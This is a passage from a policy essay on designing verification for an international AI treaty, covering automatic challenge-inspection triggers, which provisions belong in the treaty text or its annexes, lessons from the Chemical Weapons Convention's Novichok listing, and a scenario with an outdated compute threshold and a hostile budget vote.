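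The study's most useful proposal would let an investigation start without a state making an accusation. A new organisation would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud services, and unusual computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that formal challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a powerful patron. The CWC's record is consistent with this, since no member had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, even of Syria.

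Automatic triggers need reliable alarms, and nobody has yet shown that the alarms would be reliable enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings. Researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. No published study has measured how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training. If a system wrongly flagged 5 per cent of 10,000 lawful computing jobs, it would set off 500 inspections. MIRI's later draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each member's territory.

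An alarm should lead first to a request for records, and to an inspection only if the operator cannot explain the activity. The treaty text could oblige inspectors to follow up alarms, and an annex could define what counts as an alarm. Even a good alarm would miss many hidden sites, because a small computing cluster's electricity use looks much like that of an ordinary business.

### Why the details should be easy to change

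The CWC's 1997 inspection procedures still largely work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so inspection procedures would need continuous revision. AI capabilities could go through two to eight such cycles in a treaty's first four years.

Researchers do not agree on a starting threshold. Four of the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* set a strict limit on training, and the highest limit is 1,000 times the lowest. Scher and colleagues describe many of their figures as guesses that need further study. They also warn that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about seven, a gain that would have taken nearly two years at the usual rate.

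Technical rules can go out of date when every member must agree to an update. The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a voluntary group of states that agree on which weapons and sensitive technologies need export controls. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia used the group's consensus rule to obstruct updates after invading Ukraine, so other members adopted controls outside it. They could not expel Russia because the group has no expulsion procedure. Moving a threshold from the treaty text to an annex would achieve little if a single state could still block every change.

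Entrenchment could also lock in a mistaken idea of what inspectors should look for. If the text let them investigate only large training runs in data centres, developers could get around the rule in several ways described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. They can transfer a large model's abilities to a smaller one, or improve a model's answers by using more computing power after training. Start-ups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. The text should therefore define the power by the prohibited act, and an annex should list the places and equipment that inspectors examine.

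An investigator with permanent powers could also do lasting harm. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. The limits on inspectors, such as duties of confidentiality, therefore need as much protection as their powers. Otherwise, a majority could loosen the limits by changing an annex.

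Leading states might refuse to sign a treaty, or leave it later. The United States withdrew in 2002 from a missile defence treaty with Moscow that had no expiry date, and in 2018 from the nuclear deal with Iran. Russia stopped inspections under New START, a nuclear arms treaty whose text provided for them, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later without withdrawing. Wasil concludes that agreements depend on continued support from major powers, whatever the inspectors' formal authority.

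Finke expects governments to want a plausible way to leave a treaty, because their views on the risks and benefits of AI may change quickly. Omitting an exit clause would not reassure them, because under the general law of treaties a member usually cannot withdraw without one unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies it.

These examples are a stronger argument against permanent limits on AI than against giving investigators secure powers. Wasil thinks the aim should be to gain time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years, rather than to delay advanced AI forever. The investigators' powers could last as long as the limits do. Entrenching those powers cannot keep a major power in the treaty, but a state that wanted to escape investigation would have to leave the treaty or break it openly. Under a renewable mandate, it could let the investigation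 expire and remain a respectable member.

### Which verification methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 methods by how soon governments could use them. Physical inspection is ready now. A meter built into each chip to count its operations could take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. Treaty text that required such meters from the first day would repeat the CWC's mistake of setting a deadline that its members could not meet.

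Baker and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about six broader approaches. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could give some assurance with little preparation, though their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. States could probably get around security features in chips, or monitoring devices attached to chips, until researchers had made substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart find that most methods need years of development, but physical access can often substitute for the missing technology.

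Some AI verification tools are held back by a lack of legal authority. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that nuclear inspectors use. Independent researchers could soon build a public database of company announcements, patents and chip shipments, because they would need nobody's permission. Complete inventories of data-centre hardware would be technically simple to compile, but they are much less feasible for now because no international body has the power to demand them.

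Inspectors with full access could count chips and estimate how much computation a training run used, but they could not yet certify that the resulting model was safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check. There is no comparable way to detect in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

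Today's verification methods depend mainly on permission to enter buildings, demand records and question people, which the treaty text can grant. Better methods belong in an annex because they require engineering that nobody can reliably schedule.

### What goes in the text and what goes in the annexes

The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets members make administrative or technical changes to most of its annexes without the full amendment needed to change its main text.

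They used the easier procedure after the attack on Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in March 2018. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that were not on the CWC's list of controlled chemicals. Russia objected to a proposal by Canada, the Netherlands and the United States to add these agents, but accepted it once members agreed to add other chemicals Russia had proposed, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The Conference approved the changes on 27 November 2019, and they took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2019). Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, calls the change a "technical fix".

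The procedure worked, even though Britain had blamed Russia for the attack. But it took 27 months from the poisoning, and Chemistry World reported that members had never added a chemical to the list before. If an AI threshold took that long to change, and progress continued at the threefold yearly rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run at the legal limit could produce a model that would have needed about 12 times as much computation at the start of that period.

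Several AI proposals separate principles from details. Scher and colleagues put their figures in the text to make the draft concrete, but expect that a real agreement might leave them out. Under *Article XIV* of the earlier MIRI draft, from If Anyone Builds It, a majority of that treaty's Executive Council could approve new definitions and methods, but changing an article's purpose or the voting procedures would need an amendment. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* considers a framework convention, a treaty that states general duties and leaves the specifics to later agreements called protocols. Leaving the power to investigate for later would be risky, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows. Scholefield and colleagues pass on advice from Maas and Villalobos, who support the idea of a framework convention, to specify the verification arrangements and create an institution at the outset, with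 a timetable for negotiating the protocols.

The table combines these ideas into a design. Items marked "inference" are the author's own conclusions and do not come from any of the treaties or proposals.

| Provision | Where it goes | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Power to investigate and report breaches | Text | CWC and IAEA Statute |
| Explicit power to name who was responsible | Text | Inference from the legal dispute over the IIT |
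| Duty to admit inspectors and answer questions | Text | CWC, extended by inference to questioning |
| Investigations that start without an accusation | Text | Andersson Sundén and colleagues |
| No vote for the accused state on its own case | Text | CWC rule on challenge inspections, extended by inference to the whole case |
| Each member's share of the costs | Text | IAEA Statute and the earlier MIRI draft, which make all members pay |
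| Old budget continues until members adopt a new one | Text | Inference from the OPCW's budget votes |
| Investigators' mandate continues without renewal | Text | Both MIRI drafts |
| Thresholds and inspection methods | Annex | Scher and colleagues and If Anyone Builds It |
| Review every year | Annex | *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, for thresholds; inference for methods |
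| Threshold falls each year unless two thirds of members voting object | Annex | Inference from the speed of AI progress |

The treaty's funding formula should fix each member's share but not the total budget. According to the Uppsala study, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Fixing the budget in the treaty text could leave the agency unable to hire people who understand what they are inspecting.

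### An outdated threshold and a hostile budget vote

Suppose a treaty with many members bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. In its second year, inspectors are investigating a leading AI power over a suspected illegal run. Algorithms have improved, so the threshold is now too high, but the suspected state opposes both lowering it and approving the agency's new budget. That state pays 22 per cent of the agency's costs, about the American share at the OPCW. The outcome depends heavily on the treaty's design.

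| | Mandate renewed each year by consensus | Power and threshold both in the text | Power in the text, threshold in an annex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investigation | The suspect can end it at the next renewal | Continues | Continues |
| The threshold | The suspect can block a change | The suspect can block an amendment | Falls unless two thirds object |
| The budget | The suspect can block it | Depends on the budget rule | The old budget continues |

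If the threshold were in an annex, it would fall by a factor of three each year, to about 3.3 × 10²³ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. The suspect could stop this only by persuading two thirds of the members who vote. The same rule would prevent a small group from keeping an outdated limit, as Russia did with export controls.

However, a ban on some AI research might slow progress, and the formula would then lower the threshold faster than safety required. After just over four years, the threshold would reach 10²² operations, the level at which MIRI's later draft only begins to require monitoring. The annual review would have to correct this, and members might struggle to reach the two-thirds majority needed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) expects countries to renegotiate thresholds continuously instead, partly because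 nothing could stop a country that makes its own chips from ignoring a limit it disliked. An automatic reduction would not solve that problem, but it would give those talks a starting point.

A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce. At the two-year limit, 1,000 H100s could complete a prohibited run in about 31 hours, compared with 12 days at the original limit. An annex can keep the rule up to date, but inspectors would still need a way to find clusters that satellites miss.

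Investigators should apply the threshold that was in force when the run took place. Otherwise the suspect could campaign for a looser threshold to make its earlier conduct lawful, or its rivals could use a stricter one to condemn a run that had been legal. None of the AI drafts states this rule explicitly, so it is another inference.

The suspected state could not block the budget by voting against it, but it could still refuse to pay. The OPCW aims to hold a reserve of about a tenth of its annual budget, which would cover a 22 per cent shortfall for roughly half a year. A reserve of a quarter of the budget would last just over a year. The treaty text could require a reserve of that size and give open investigations first claim on it.

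In case the suspect then shuts inspectors out, the treaty could include the IAEA's rule that being unable to verify is itself a reason to report a state. Every member would receive either a finding or a formal record of the refusal. Governments would still have to decide how to respond, and the suspect's allies might protect it at that stage, as Russia protected Syria in the Security Council.

The hardest problem is getting the United States and China to join, because they might reject a treaty that gave them no vote on accusations against themselves. Under Finke's plan, the limits on AI would last five years. If members had not agreed by then on conditions for relaxing them, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. Negotiators could also let investigators keep their powers for two years after the limits end, but only over breaches committed while the limits applied. Finke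 does not propose this rule. It would tell a government when the investigators' powers would end, and would stop it from escaping an open case by waiting for the limits to expire.
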